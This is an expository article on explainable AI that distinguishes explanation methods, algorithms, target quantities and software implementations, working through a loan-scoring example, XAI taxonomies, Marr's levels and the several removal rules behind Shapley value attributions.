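# Explanation methods and the algorithms that implement them in explainable AI

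## Explanation methods, algorithms and the models they explain

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of its work concerns models already in use that predict well for reasons nobody can readily state. Researchers have published many procedures for explaining such models, which fall into far fewer kinds. An explanation method is a general way of explaining a model, such as scoring its input features by importance. An XAI algorithm is a specific step-by-step procedure for applying a method, such as one that computes those scores. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the literature often uses one word for both.

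Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans. The model takes three features of an application (yearly income, existing debt and years in the present job) and returns a score for how likely the applicant is to repay. It consists of five hundred small decision trees, each a flow chart of yes-or-no tests, and the score is the sum of their outputs. A person could read any one tree but cannot follow all five hundred at once, which makes the model a black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses that term for any model whose reasoning people cannot understand, either because the owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex.

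The lender could instead have fitted a single shallow tree and read the answer from it. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that directly interpretable models such as shallow trees can match opaque ones on well-structured data with meaningful features. Developers still often choose an opaque model for its accuracy or because it is available off the shelf. They then need post hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains the trained model.

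Post hoc explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the score of an applicant whom the lender turned down. The lender's risk officer may want a global explanation, which covers the whole model, to learn how it treats debt across all applicants.

Explanation algorithms also differ in the access they need to the model. A model-agnostic algorithm uses only inputs and outputs. It might submit the same application a thousand times with altered figures and record how the score changes, and it would still work if the lender replaced the trees with a neural network. A model-specific algorithm might instead read the thresholds at which each tree splits, which a neural network doesn't have. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation in the computer analysis of tissue images, treats timing, access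 and scope as independent of one another, though most procedures in that specialty are post hoc, model-specific and local.

Many post hoc algorithms use a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box either across all inputs or near one input. The surrogate's accuracy is how well its outputs match what really happened, and its fidelity is how well they match the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity and still be inaccurate, because the black box it imitates may be inaccurate. For example, if a surrogate tree gives the same decision as a loan model on 920 of 1,000 applications, its fidelity on those 1,000 applications is 92%, regardless of which applicants later repaid.

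### Liao, Gruen and Miller's distinction

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, define an explanation method as "a pattern or mechanism to explain ML models". Several algorithms can generate the same type of explanation but may differ in performance or in the models they apply to. In the lending example, the procedure that submits altered applications and the procedure that reads the trees could both produce a list that ranks debt first, above income. The lender may still care which one ran, because one may take much longer, give a different list when run again (a lack of stability), or apply only to trees.

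Liao and colleagues' taxonomy contains nine methods in four categories and matches each method to questions a user might ask. Four of the questions come from earlier research on software that adapts to its user's situation: "How does the model work overall?", "Why this prediction?", "Why not another?" and "What if the input changed?" Liao and colleagues added "How to be that" (what would have to change for a different prediction) and "How to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction).

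| Category | Explanation method | What the user receives | Example algorithms | User questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the model | Global feature importance | The weights of the features that the model uses | GoldenEye, which randomises features | How |
| | Decision-tree approximation | A readable tree that approximates the model | Trees evolved by genetic programming | How, Why, Why not, What if |
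| | Rule extraction | If-then rules that approximate the model | Rule extraction from groups of neural networks | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| Explain a prediction | Local feature importance and saliency | How each feature, or part of an image or text, contributed | LIME, SHAP | Why |
| | Local rules or trees | A rule or tree path that guarantees the prediction | Anchors | Why, How to still be this |
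| Inspect counterfactuals | Feature influence or relevance | How the prediction moves as one feature changes, often as a graph | Partial dependence plots | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
| | Contrastive or counterfactual features | The features whose change would alter the prediction | Contrastive explanations method | Why, Why not, How to be that |
| Give examples | Prototypical examples | Similar cases with the same outcome | Bayesian case model | Why, How to still be this |
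| | Counterfactual example | A slightly different case with another outcome | DiCE | Why, Why not, How to be that |

LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. A method that the table lists with several questions may answer some of them only partly. For example, a tree that approximates the whole loan model can suggest why one applicant was rejected, but the approximation may not hold for that applicant. The difference between methods is sometimes small. Anyone who has the original application and a counterfactual example can find the counterfactual features by comparing the two.

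Liao and colleagues developed the taxonomy to help designers choose explanation methods. They interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, whose work includes finding out what users want and negotiating it with engineers. Existing guidance on choosing XAI algorithms was written for data scientists and sorted the options by facts about the development process, such as whether an explanation applied before or after training. That gives little help to a designer who knows that doctors keep asking "why not the other drug?" The interviewees described skill gaps in matching users' needs to what the tools could do. Liao and colleagues therefore classified explanations by the form in which users see them, and left out the model's complexity and the range of models an algorithm applies to. In the process they propose, a designer identifies the users' question, uses the table to find a suitable method,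 and then picks an algorithm with a data scientist.

One interview shows why the distinction between methods and algorithms matters. A practitioner working on a sales-inventory tool complained that LIME could identify the boot cut as the reason a garment would not sell, but not whether a skinny cut would sell better. A more precise algorithm for feature importance would not have helped her, because she was asking a What if question and needed a different explanation method.

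Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees all worked for one company and spoke for users rather than being users themselves, and that the table may be over-simplified. The table nonetheless offered a workable division of labour.

### The earlier classification by Guidotti and colleagues

Liao and colleagues say that existing taxonomies commonly draw the distinction, which slightly overstates the case. The taxonomy they started from, by Guidotti and colleagues, draws essentially the same distinction but in different terms.

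Guidotti and colleagues sort the literature by four properties. The first is the problem: explaining the whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting how the black box behaves, or designing a transparent model. The second is the "explanator", the means used to explain the black box. They list eight: decision trees, decision rules, feature importance, salient masks (highlighted regions of an image or text), sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots, prototypes and neuron activations. The third is the type of black box, such as a neural network or an ensemble of trees, and the fourth is the type of data, which may be tables, images or text.

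Their formal definitions come close to separating method from algorithm. To explain a whole model, one needs a function *f* that takes the black box *b* and a dataset *D* and returns a comprehensible predictor *c*:

*f*(*b*, *D*) = *c*

Here *c* must imitate *b*, and a person must be able to derive an explanation from *c*. If *c* is a decision tree, the tree itself is the explanation. The definition doesn't specify how *f* works, and the survey covers papers that implement *f* in different ways. Its summary table has twelve entries in which a decision tree explains a whole model: four for neural networks, seven for tree ensembles and one for any model. In Liao and colleagues' terms, these entries are twelve algorithms for one explanation method.

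The list of explanators is less consistent than the formula. A decision tree is a form an explanation can take, whereas sensitivity analysis is a way of investigating a model and could produce a chart or a ranking. The phrase "pattern or mechanism" in the later definition is ambiguous in the same way, so neither source gives a firm test of when two algorithms share a method.

The survey is more precise about what access an algorithm needs to the model. Trepan, an algorithm from 1996, was designed to build a decision tree from a neural network's outputs. Because it only submits inputs and collects outputs, Guidotti and colleagues count it as generalisable to any black box. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021), a sequel by an overlapping team, nevertheless lists Trepan as model-specific. Presumably the sequel classifies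 Trepan by the model it was designed for, while the earlier survey classifies it by the access it requires, which is what a lender choosing software needs to know.

### Target and implementation

Naming the method and the algorithm is not quite enough to describe an explanation. Two algorithms that score features may give different scores to a feature such as debt. One may have computed its scores badly, or the two may have been computing different things, and we cannot tell which from the word "method".

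What an algorithm is meant to compute still has to be defined, separately from how it computes it. Statisticians call this target quantity an estimand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define an estimand as a quantity that would answer the question of interest if someone could compute it exactly, and an estimator as a procedure that approximates it from data. They find that in research on the internals of language models, a word such as "feature" or "circuit" can refer to different estimands, which makes results hard to compare across papers. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) had already traced many disputes over the right way to sample data to an unstated disagreement about what the explanation is supposed to explain. Once the target is defined, the difference between it and an algorithm's output is called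 estimation error.

The implementation is the software that runs the algorithm, with its default settings and numerical precision. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) sets out a standard description of explanation tools, partly to expose discrepancies between an approach's theoretical qualities and the properties of its implementations.

For the applicant whom the lender turned down, a complete entry could read as follows.

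| Question | Explanation method | Target | XAI algorithm | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant get a low score? | Local feature importance | Each feature's Shapley value for the model's log-odds output, with values from past applications in place of absent features | Interventional TreeSHAP | `TreeExplainer` in the Python package shap, with 100 past applications as background data and raw output |

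A Shapley value is a player's average contribution to a cooperative game over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the features. The model cannot run with a feature missing, so a convention called the removal rule supplies a value for each feature that has not yet joined. Log-odds rescale probability so that zero means an even chance.

Suppose the loan model's average output over the background applications is 1.2, and the software returns −0.9 for income, −1.1 for debt and +0.2 for years in the job. The four numbers add up to −0.6, the model's raw output for this applicant, which corresponds to a probability of repayment of about 35%. A loan officer would be wrong to read the −1.1 as a change in probability, because a probability cannot fall by 110 percentage points.

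Small changes to the software call can change the algorithm or even the target of the explanation. According to SHAP's documentation, `TreeExplainer` uses the interventional removal rule if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it uses counts of the training examples that went down each branch of the trees, which changes the target but not the method. Asking for probabilities instead of raw output also changes the target. The `approximate` option switches to a different algorithm, which uses a single order of the features and gives too much weight to the lower splits of a tree. Defaults also change between versions, and the automatic choice of removal rule arrived only in version 0.47. Another package, shapiq, also has a class called `TreeExplainer`, which uses the rule based on branch counts by default.

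### Unsettled names

Few authors keep to this vocabulary. *WebXAII* (2025) describes LIME as a "local explanation method", and the pathology review calls SHAP a method too. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) prefers "explanation algorithms", and criticizes papers for often introducing new ones without discussing how to interpret them. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses "XAI algorithms" and "XAI methods" interchangeably. Two years after Liao drew the distinction, Liao and Varshney called LIME and SHAP algorithms in their text but listed both under "Example XAI methods" in a table. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists misleading nomenclature among the obstacles to building any taxonomy of the field.

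Some papers do make this distinction, but in other terms. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates how a system generates an explanation from what information the user will see, and notes that other surveys analyse the two together. Readers therefore have to work out from context whether "method" in a given paper means a type of explanation, such as feature importance, or an algorithm, such as LIME.

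"SHAP" is the worst case because the name covers three levels at once: the method, the algorithm and the software. SHAP's home page describes it as a game-theoretic approach to explaining any model and, a few lines later, gives the command to install it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms and describes several types of Shapley value attribution, which differ in how they remove a feature. Some of the algorithms are model-agnostic, while others require a linear model, a set of trees or a deep network. Bodria and colleagues give SHAP a single line in their summary table and mark it model-agnostic, which is wrong for the TreeSHAP algorithm in the lender's entry. A credit report that states only that the lender "used SHAP" leaves out the removal rule, the algorithm and the software version.

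## When two algorithms implement the same method

A lender that records its explanation method and its XAI algorithm separately assumes that it made two decisions. Three premises support that assumption:

1. An explanation answers a question about a model.
2. Someone can define the content of the answer without describing a procedure for producing it.
3. More than one procedure can produce that content.

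If all three hold, choosing a method means deciding what to tell the user, and choosing an algorithm means deciding how to compute it. Similarly, a bank summarising its customers' incomes must first choose between the mean and the median. If it chooses the mean, it can then add up every income or estimate the figure from a sample of 500.

### Objections to the premises

Some outputs of XAI algorithms don't answer any question that a person would ask. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that a post hoc explanation is first of all a statistic of a function, meaning a simpler mathematical object that summarises the model. They say this statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this condition because they formalise the question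 of what would need to change to get a different prediction, but in the paper's view many feature-importance scores do not. This objection narrows the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a designer has no grounds for choosing an output if nobody can say which question it answers.

*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand them. This definition is a harder test for the premise about content, because it makes any new procedure a new explanation. But the paper also names the output of the process, the explanans, and treats it as a separate item when comparing algorithms. It lists the same inputs and the same kind of output (the weights of a linear model) for LIME and SHAP, then describes separately how each algorithm finds the weights and what the weights mean. Whether a new procedure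 gives a new explanation is therefore mostly a dispute about the word "explanation".

A more serious difficulty is that some procedures come with no account of what they should produce. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) criticize a circularity in which "the method defines the problem it solves". Their example is LIME, whose inventors did not say which features would be correct to highlight. Every deterministic algorithm computes some function, which is what Bordt and colleagues mean by "algorithm". If that function is also the target, the algorithm can never be wrong, and calling it accurate tells a user nothing. A useful definition of the target has to allow for error, so the premise holds for some algorithms and fails for others.

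Two neural networks can compute the same function with different internal weights, and Bordt and colleagues note that explanation algorithms for deep networks often depend on those weights. Such an algorithm might explain the two networks differently even though their outputs are always the same. Its target can still have an independent definition, but that definition must mention the weights. A model-agnostic algorithm could not share that target because it doesn't use the weights.

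The premise that several procedures can produce the same content needs only some cases in which they do, such as exact and sampled calculations of one quantity. A critic can object that feature-importance algorithms often disagree. Bordt and colleagues infer from such disagreements that the algorithms cannot all be formalising the same concept, unlike the three quite different definitions of computability that mathematicians proposed, which turned out to be equivalent. The disagreements make a shared label such as "feature importance" poor evidence of shared content, but they do not refute the premise.

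Even if the premises hold, the two decisions may affect each other. Haufe and colleagues describe work by Karimi and colleagues on algorithmic recourse, which is advice about what a person could change to get a different outcome from a model. Their original target was the smallest intervention that would change the model's output, given a causal model of how the features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues then showed that finding it generally requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which nobody can recover from observational data alone. So they changed the target to something they could compute under weaker assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the causal model, and developed algorithms for that.

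### Three criteria of sameness

Two algorithms might count as implementing the same method if their outputs have the same form, they answer the same question, or they share a target. Anyone can check the form by looking at the output. Checking the question requires asking what the user learns from the output. Checking the target takes more work because somebody has to write it down first.

The definition that Bordt and colleagues give for a statistic of a function provides a template:

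*F*(*f*, *D*, *x*) = a list of numbers

Here *f* is the model, *D* is a probability distribution over inputs, and *x* is the input whose prediction needs explaining. Two algorithms share a target if both are meant to compute the same *F* with the same *D*, whatever steps they take.

A practical test of whether two algorithms implement the same method is whether their outputs would match given unlimited computation and data. If they would, any difference between their actual outputs is estimation error; otherwise, the algorithms are computing different things. In statistical terms, the method defines the estimand and each algorithm is an estimator.

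*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) applies the separation between method and algorithm to data attribution, which explains a model's behaviour by the training examples that influenced it. If two algorithms have the same specification but rank the examples differently, at least one contains approximation error, although the disagreement doesn't show which. Algorithms with different specifications can produce different rankings even when both are exact. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) covers systems whose behaviour affects the data they later learn from, and finds that disagreements about these systems are usually about which scenario to study rather than the quality of the estimates. For example, after removing one experience from the record, one researcher may keep the later data unchanged, while another lets the altered system collect new data.

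Two algorithms implement the same method only if their outputs coincide for every model to which both apply. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that several algorithms for neural networks, including gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, reduce to the model's weights when the model is linear. Someone who tested these algorithms only on linear models would wrongly conclude that they share a target.

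"Unlimited data" must also mean data from the same source. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most algorithms that divide a prediction among features compute quantities relative to a chosen reference distribution. If one algorithm compares an applicant with all past applicants and another compares her only with those who got a loan, more data will make both answers more precise but won't make them agree.

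Counterfactual explanations fit the statistical analogy less well. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) points out that an estimand in causal inference is a difference between outcomes, whereas a counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the best combination of feature values. Such a search can have several equally good answers. Suppose an applicant would succeed with either 5,000 less debt or 5,000 more income, and the lender treats these as equally large changes. Two correct algorithms could then return different answers. They share a target if the same set of answers counts as best under both.

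### Four test pairs

Suppose the lender wants to know how a rejected applicant's debt affected her score, compared with the debts of its 10,000 past applicants. One algorithm replaces her debt with each of theirs in turn and averages the 10,000 changes in the score. A faster algorithm does the same with 200 past applicants drawn at random. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the faster algorithm will typically miss the exact average by about 0.06 (0.8 divided by the square root of 200). This error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so the faster algorithm estimates the same quantity that the first computes exactly.

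**Two bar charts that look alike.** Replace the loan model with a simple formula, in which income and debt are in units of 10,000:

score = 0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt

An applicant earns 20,000 and owes 30,000. The average past applicant earned 50,000 and owed 30,000. Two common ways of scoring the features give these results:

| Quantity in the chart | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: change in the score per extra 10,000 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
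| Contribution: effect on the score relative to the average applicant | −0.9 | 0 |

Each row would make a bar chart with one bar per feature. Debt has the longer bar in the sensitivity chart and no bar in the contribution chart, though both charts are exactly right. Joshi and colleagues list both kinds of quantity among the implicit estimands of feature attribution, and note that SHAP's target differs from local sensitivity.

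Both charts also answer the question "Why this prediction?", at least loosely. Distinguishing them by question requires more precise questions, such as "How would the score respond to a little more debt?" and "What makes this score differ from the average?" Questions that precise already define the target in words.

**A decision tree and the rules read off it.** Suppose a surrogate tree tests whether an applicant's debt exceeds 40,000 and, if it does, whether the income is below 60,000. Each path through the tree becomes a rule:

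- If the debt is 40,000 or less, accept.
- If the debt is above 40,000 and the income is 60,000 or more, accept.
- If the debt is above 40,000 and the income is below 60,000, reject.

The tree and the rules give the same answer for every possible applicant, so they have the same fidelity on any set of inputs. Liao and colleagues' table lists trees and rules in separate rows but matches both to the same four questions. A diagram and a text can never be identical, so the test has to compare their answers for each applicant rather than how they look.

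Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022) gives some support for this. It treats a surrogate model as a kind of result and lists rules separately, as an output format. On that view, the tree and its rules are one explanation in two formats. But the equivalence doesn't extend to every set of rules. Each applicant follows exactly one path through a tree, whereas an algorithm that learns rules directly may produce two that apply to the same applicant and disagree, or leave some applicants without any rule.

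Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains how a neural network classified an image. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) describes LRP as starting at the output and working backwards. At each layer, it uses the network's activations and weights to calculate how much responsibility each unit bears for activity in the next layer, until every pixel has a value. Suppose such a procedure defines "responsibility" only by its own steps, and an engineer writes a variant that uses a slightly different formula to divide responsibility and produces a cleaner picture. Even unlimited computation cannot settle which is more accurate, because both procedures already run to completion. The variant could be an improvement, a mistake or a different explanation, and nobody can tell which until someone states what the values should be.

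| Pair | Same output form? | Same question? | Same target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average and sampled average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitivity chart and contribution chart | Yes | Only if the question is loose | No |
| Decision tree and the rules read off it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saliency procedure and its variant | Yes | Apparently | Neither has one |

Output form is a poor criterion, because it groups the two charts together and separates the tree from its own rules. The question an explanation answers is closer to what Liao and colleagues mean by a method, and it lets a designer treat both charts as local feature importance. But two algorithms must also share a target before the lender can swap one for the other and change only the computing time and error. A reasonable rule is that two algorithms implement the same method if their explanations answer the same question with the same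 kind of content, and that their accuracy can be compared only if they also share a target.

### Why taxonomies disagree about the same algorithm

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that present or discuss taxonomies of explanation procedures, though he doesn't claim the review is systematic. Some taxonomies sort procedures by functioning, meaning how they extract information from the model, for example by altering its inputs or using its internal structure. Others sort by result, such as feature importance, a surrogate model or an example. The remaining papers use independent dimensions, such as local versus global, or mix several approaches. Sorting by result comes close to sorting by method, while sorting by functioning groups algorithms by technique.

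Neither classification determines the other. Speith observes that altering a model's inputs can produce feature scores or a surrogate model, and that a surrogate model can be built from altered inputs or from the model's internal structure. This supports treating the choice of method and the choice of algorithm as separate decisions.

It also explains much of the confusion over individual algorithms. Speith compares five taxonomies that include LIME. They class it as a surrogate model, explanation by simplification, perturbation-based feature importance, explaining with surrogates, and "mixed" output. These labels conflict less than they seem to, because each describes part of how LIME works. LIME alters the input, fits a simple model to the results and presents that model's weights as feature scores. "Simplification" in these papers is another name for using a surrogate.

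Taxonomies disagree about how to classify DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, two algorithms for neural networks. One taxonomy calls DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Another puts integrated gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure. The likely reason is that both algorithms use inputs other than the real one as well as the network's internal workings. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of inputs between a baseline and the real input. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the real input with those on a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers. Either label is therefore defensible if a taxonomy allows only one. The taxonomies that classify the two algorithms by result agree that both produce feature importance.

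Sorting by result is also ambiguous. One taxonomy classifies counterfactual explanations as local, another as example-based, and Speith puts them under feature relevance. He recommends recording functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions, and allowing an algorithm more than one entry in each.

Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found similar problems. Six procedures appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of the six were classified inconsistently. Søgaard concludes that a taxonomy should leave out the form of the output, because LIME's output can be statistics, coefficients, rules or pictures. His own taxonomy classifies procedures by whether they are local or global, and whether they run forwards or backwards through the network. This helps researchers prove things about a whole class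 of algorithms, but it would not help a designer see that the exact and sampled averages are alike in a way that the two bar charts are not.

### The parallel with Marr's levels

Cognitive science has a similar division. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an account of any information-processing system should cover three levels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) summarises them as the system's goal, stated as a transformation from inputs to outputs; the representations and algorithm that carry it out; and the physical or software medium that runs them. For an explanation tool, these levels correspond to the target, the XAI algorithm and the implementation.

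One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register, whose purpose is to add. One register might use gears and another a chip, and they might carry digits differently, but both have the same purpose. A wrong total is an error because the correct sum doesn't depend on how the register works.

Zednik brought Marr's levels into explainable AI, but he applied them to the model rather than to the tool that explains it. He uses the example of a system that assesses the risk of a loan:

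- *What* does it do? It assigns a risk value to each combination of income, date of birth and address.
- *Why* does it do that? Its values track certain regularities among real applicants.
- *How* does it do it? It might combine the inputs into learned categories, one of which happens to resemble "foolhardy".
- *Where* does this happen? It happens in particular pieces of hardware.

In Zednik's account, bank tellers mostly need to know what the system does, applicants and regulators need to know why, and engineers need to know how and where. He also distinguishes methods from algorithms in passing, describing input heatmapping as a general-purpose technique and LRP as one concrete approach to it.

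The two uses of Marr's levels are easy to confuse because an explanation can be about a model's algorithm. Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that evaluate nested sums such as (5−((2−3)+7)). They tested whether the networks worked out each bracket in turn or kept a running total. After reading the 3, a network should hold −1 under the bracket strategy and 6 under the running total. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to read the stored value from the first one's activity, and its outputs fitted the running total better. This finding concerns the first network's algorithm. The explanation tool has its own algorithm, which is the training of the smaller network, and its target is the stored value. A researcher could change the tool's algorithm while keeping the same target.

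Marr's top level also covers why a goal is appropriate. A cash register adds because shoppers owe the sum of the prices, and a machine that multiplied the prices flawlessly would be useless in a shop. Similarly, an XAI algorithm may compute its target perfectly even though that target doesn't answer the user's question. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) urges researchers to use Marr's levels when designing and discussing studies, and says these ideas are still far from commonplace in machine learning.

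### Calls to define the target first

Haufe and colleagues blame much of the field's trouble on what they call algorithm-first development, in which researchers design an algorithm and then demonstrate it on selected datasets and models. They propose that developers instead find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design an algorithm. Developers would next analyse the algorithm mathematically and test it on artificial data with known right answers. They would improve secondary qualities such as robustness last.

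A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a measurement *x*₁ equals the outcome *y* minus a nuisance quantity *x*₂, and *x*₂ is statistically independent of *y*. The best model is then

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = (*y* − *x*₂) + *x*₂ = *y*

The model gives both features a weight of 1, although *x*₂ on its own carries no information about the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another feature. Age could be a suppressor in a medical model. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, the model may need to adjust the blood pressure reading for the patient's age.

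*x*₂ is important if the score should identify features that the model uses, but not if it should identify features associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of XAI, such as scientific discovery and checking a model against expert knowledge, require the second kind of score. They report that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations can all give weight to suppressors.

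This is a fair criticism of how people read the scores, but it doesn't show that the algorithms miscalculate. As Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of the inputs the model uses, including *x*₂. A regulator who finds that a hiring model uses an applicant's sex must also know whether the model treats sex as evidence about job performance or uses it to cancel out noise. Haufe and colleagues' stronger complaint is that the inventors of these algorithms rarely state what a user may conclude from a score.

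Bordt and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing explanations with ordinary statistics. Economists choose between the mean and the median as a summary of incomes by considering what each one measures, not by running a benchmark. The lender can use a benchmark to find out which of two sampling schemes comes closer to the average they both estimate, but not to decide whether to show applicants sensitivities or contributions.

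A formalised target can still be the wrong one. No proof can show that a formula captures an intuitive concept such as importance, because the concept has no formal definition to check against. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to a proof. A researcher can show that several independent formalisations are equivalent, or list the properties any formalisation should have and show that only one has them all. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone will manage this for concepts as broad as trust. Haufe and colleagues recommend agreeing on the definition with the people who will use the explanation.

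### The case for sorting by output form

Much design work can proceed without distinguishing between such algorithms. Speith thinks that taxonomies by result suit people who are choosing an explanation for an application, because they usually know what kind their users need. He suggests that examples and feature scores are often easy to grasp without training in machine learning, whereas surrogate models suit people who know how to probe them. A designer planning a screen for rejected applicants has to decide between a bar chart and an example of a similar application that would have succeeded. The designer can plan the layout without choosing between a sensitivity chart and a contribution chart, because both would take up the same space.

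Finer classification also has a drawback. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets describe explanation tools along more than 30 dimensions, and Speith objects that so many dimensions destroy the overview people want from a taxonomy. The designers Liao and colleagues interviewed were trying to match users' questions to the available tools, and a mathematical definition of the target would not have helped most of them.

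A designer who knows only the output form can sketch the screen but cannot write an accurate caption, because the caption depends on the target. "Factors affecting your score" would fit either bar chart, but for an applicant who earns 20,000 and owes 30,000, the sensitivity chart would show that debt matters most, while the contribution chart would show that debt made no difference. An accurate caption for the sensitivity chart would say that each extra 10,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.5. For the contribution chart, it would say that the applicant's income put the score 0.9 below the average applicant's.

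## Why "Shapley values" names several quantities

The contribution chart for the rejected applicant was easy to work out because her score was a weighted sum, with one term for income and one for debt, but most models are not sums. If debt lowers a loan model's score only when income is low, part of the reduction belongs to the two features jointly, and someone has to decide how to split it. The most popular way is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. He proved that no other division has the same desirable properties. Two correct programs can still return different "Shapley values" for the same prediction, because there are several ways to turn a model into a game.

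### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game has *n* players and a function *v* that gives the payoff *v*(*S*) of every group *S*. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the profit is 10 if only Ana comes, 20 if only Ben comes, 50 if both do and nothing if neither does. Ana adds 10 if she arrives first and 30 if she arrives second, so her Shapley value is the average, 20. Ben adds 20 or 40, so his is 30. In general, player *i* receives

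*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms in every game:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the payoff of the full group, minus that of the empty group.
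- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group receive the same value.
- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any group receives zero.
- **Linearity.** If a third game pays the sum of what two others pay, each player's value in it is the sum of their values in those two.

Some papers use a shorter list of properties. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, claim that three properties, not including symmetry, are enough to make the Shapley value unique. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample to an earlier version of that claim. For example, a model might multiply three features, each equal to 1, with an absent feature treated as 0. If the features are added in one fixed order and each is credited with the change it makes, the last feature gets all the credit. The Shapley value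 gives each feature a third, but both divisions have the three properties. Adding symmetry to the list makes the uniqueness claim true.

### From a model to a game

The loan model has no payoff for "income alone" until a removal rule defines one. Below, *f* is the model, *x* is the input to explain, *S* is the set of present features and *R* is the set of absent ones. Capital *X* is an input drawn at random from the data, and E is an average over such draws.

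- Baseline rule: *v*(*S*) = *f*(*x*ₛ, *b*ᵣ), where *b* is one fixed reference input.
- Marginal rule: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*ₛ, *X*ᵣ)].
- Conditional rule: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*ₛ = *x*ₛ].

In a model that uses only income and debt, the payoff of "income alone" for an applicant who earns 20,000 depends on the rule. Under the baseline rule, the lender combines her income with one chosen debt, say 30,000, and runs the model. Under the marginal rule, the lender combines her income with each past applicant's debt and averages the scores. Under the conditional rule, the lender averages the scores of past applicants who also earned 20,000, using their actual debts. If low earners tend to owe less than other people, the marginal and conditional averages will differ.

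The marginal rule averages the baseline rule over many baselines, and it gives the same values as the conditional rule when the features are statistically independent. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational".

### A copied feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to work out in full. The model is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, which ignores *x*₂. In the data, *x*₂ always equals *x*₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model returns 1.

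| Present features | Zero baseline | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of (*x*₁, *x*₂)** | **(1, 0)** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

The rules differ most when only *x*₂ is present. The zero baseline replaces *x*₁ with 0, so the model returns 0. The marginal rule draws *x*₁ from the data regardless of *x*₂, so the average output is 0.5. Under the conditional rule, *x*₂ = 1 implies *x*₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1.

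Two players can be ordered in only two ways, so each Shapley value is the average of two differences. Under the conditional rule, *x*₂ adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.25 for *x*₁. Under the marginal rule, *x*₂ adds nothing in either order, and *x*₁ adds 0.5 in both.

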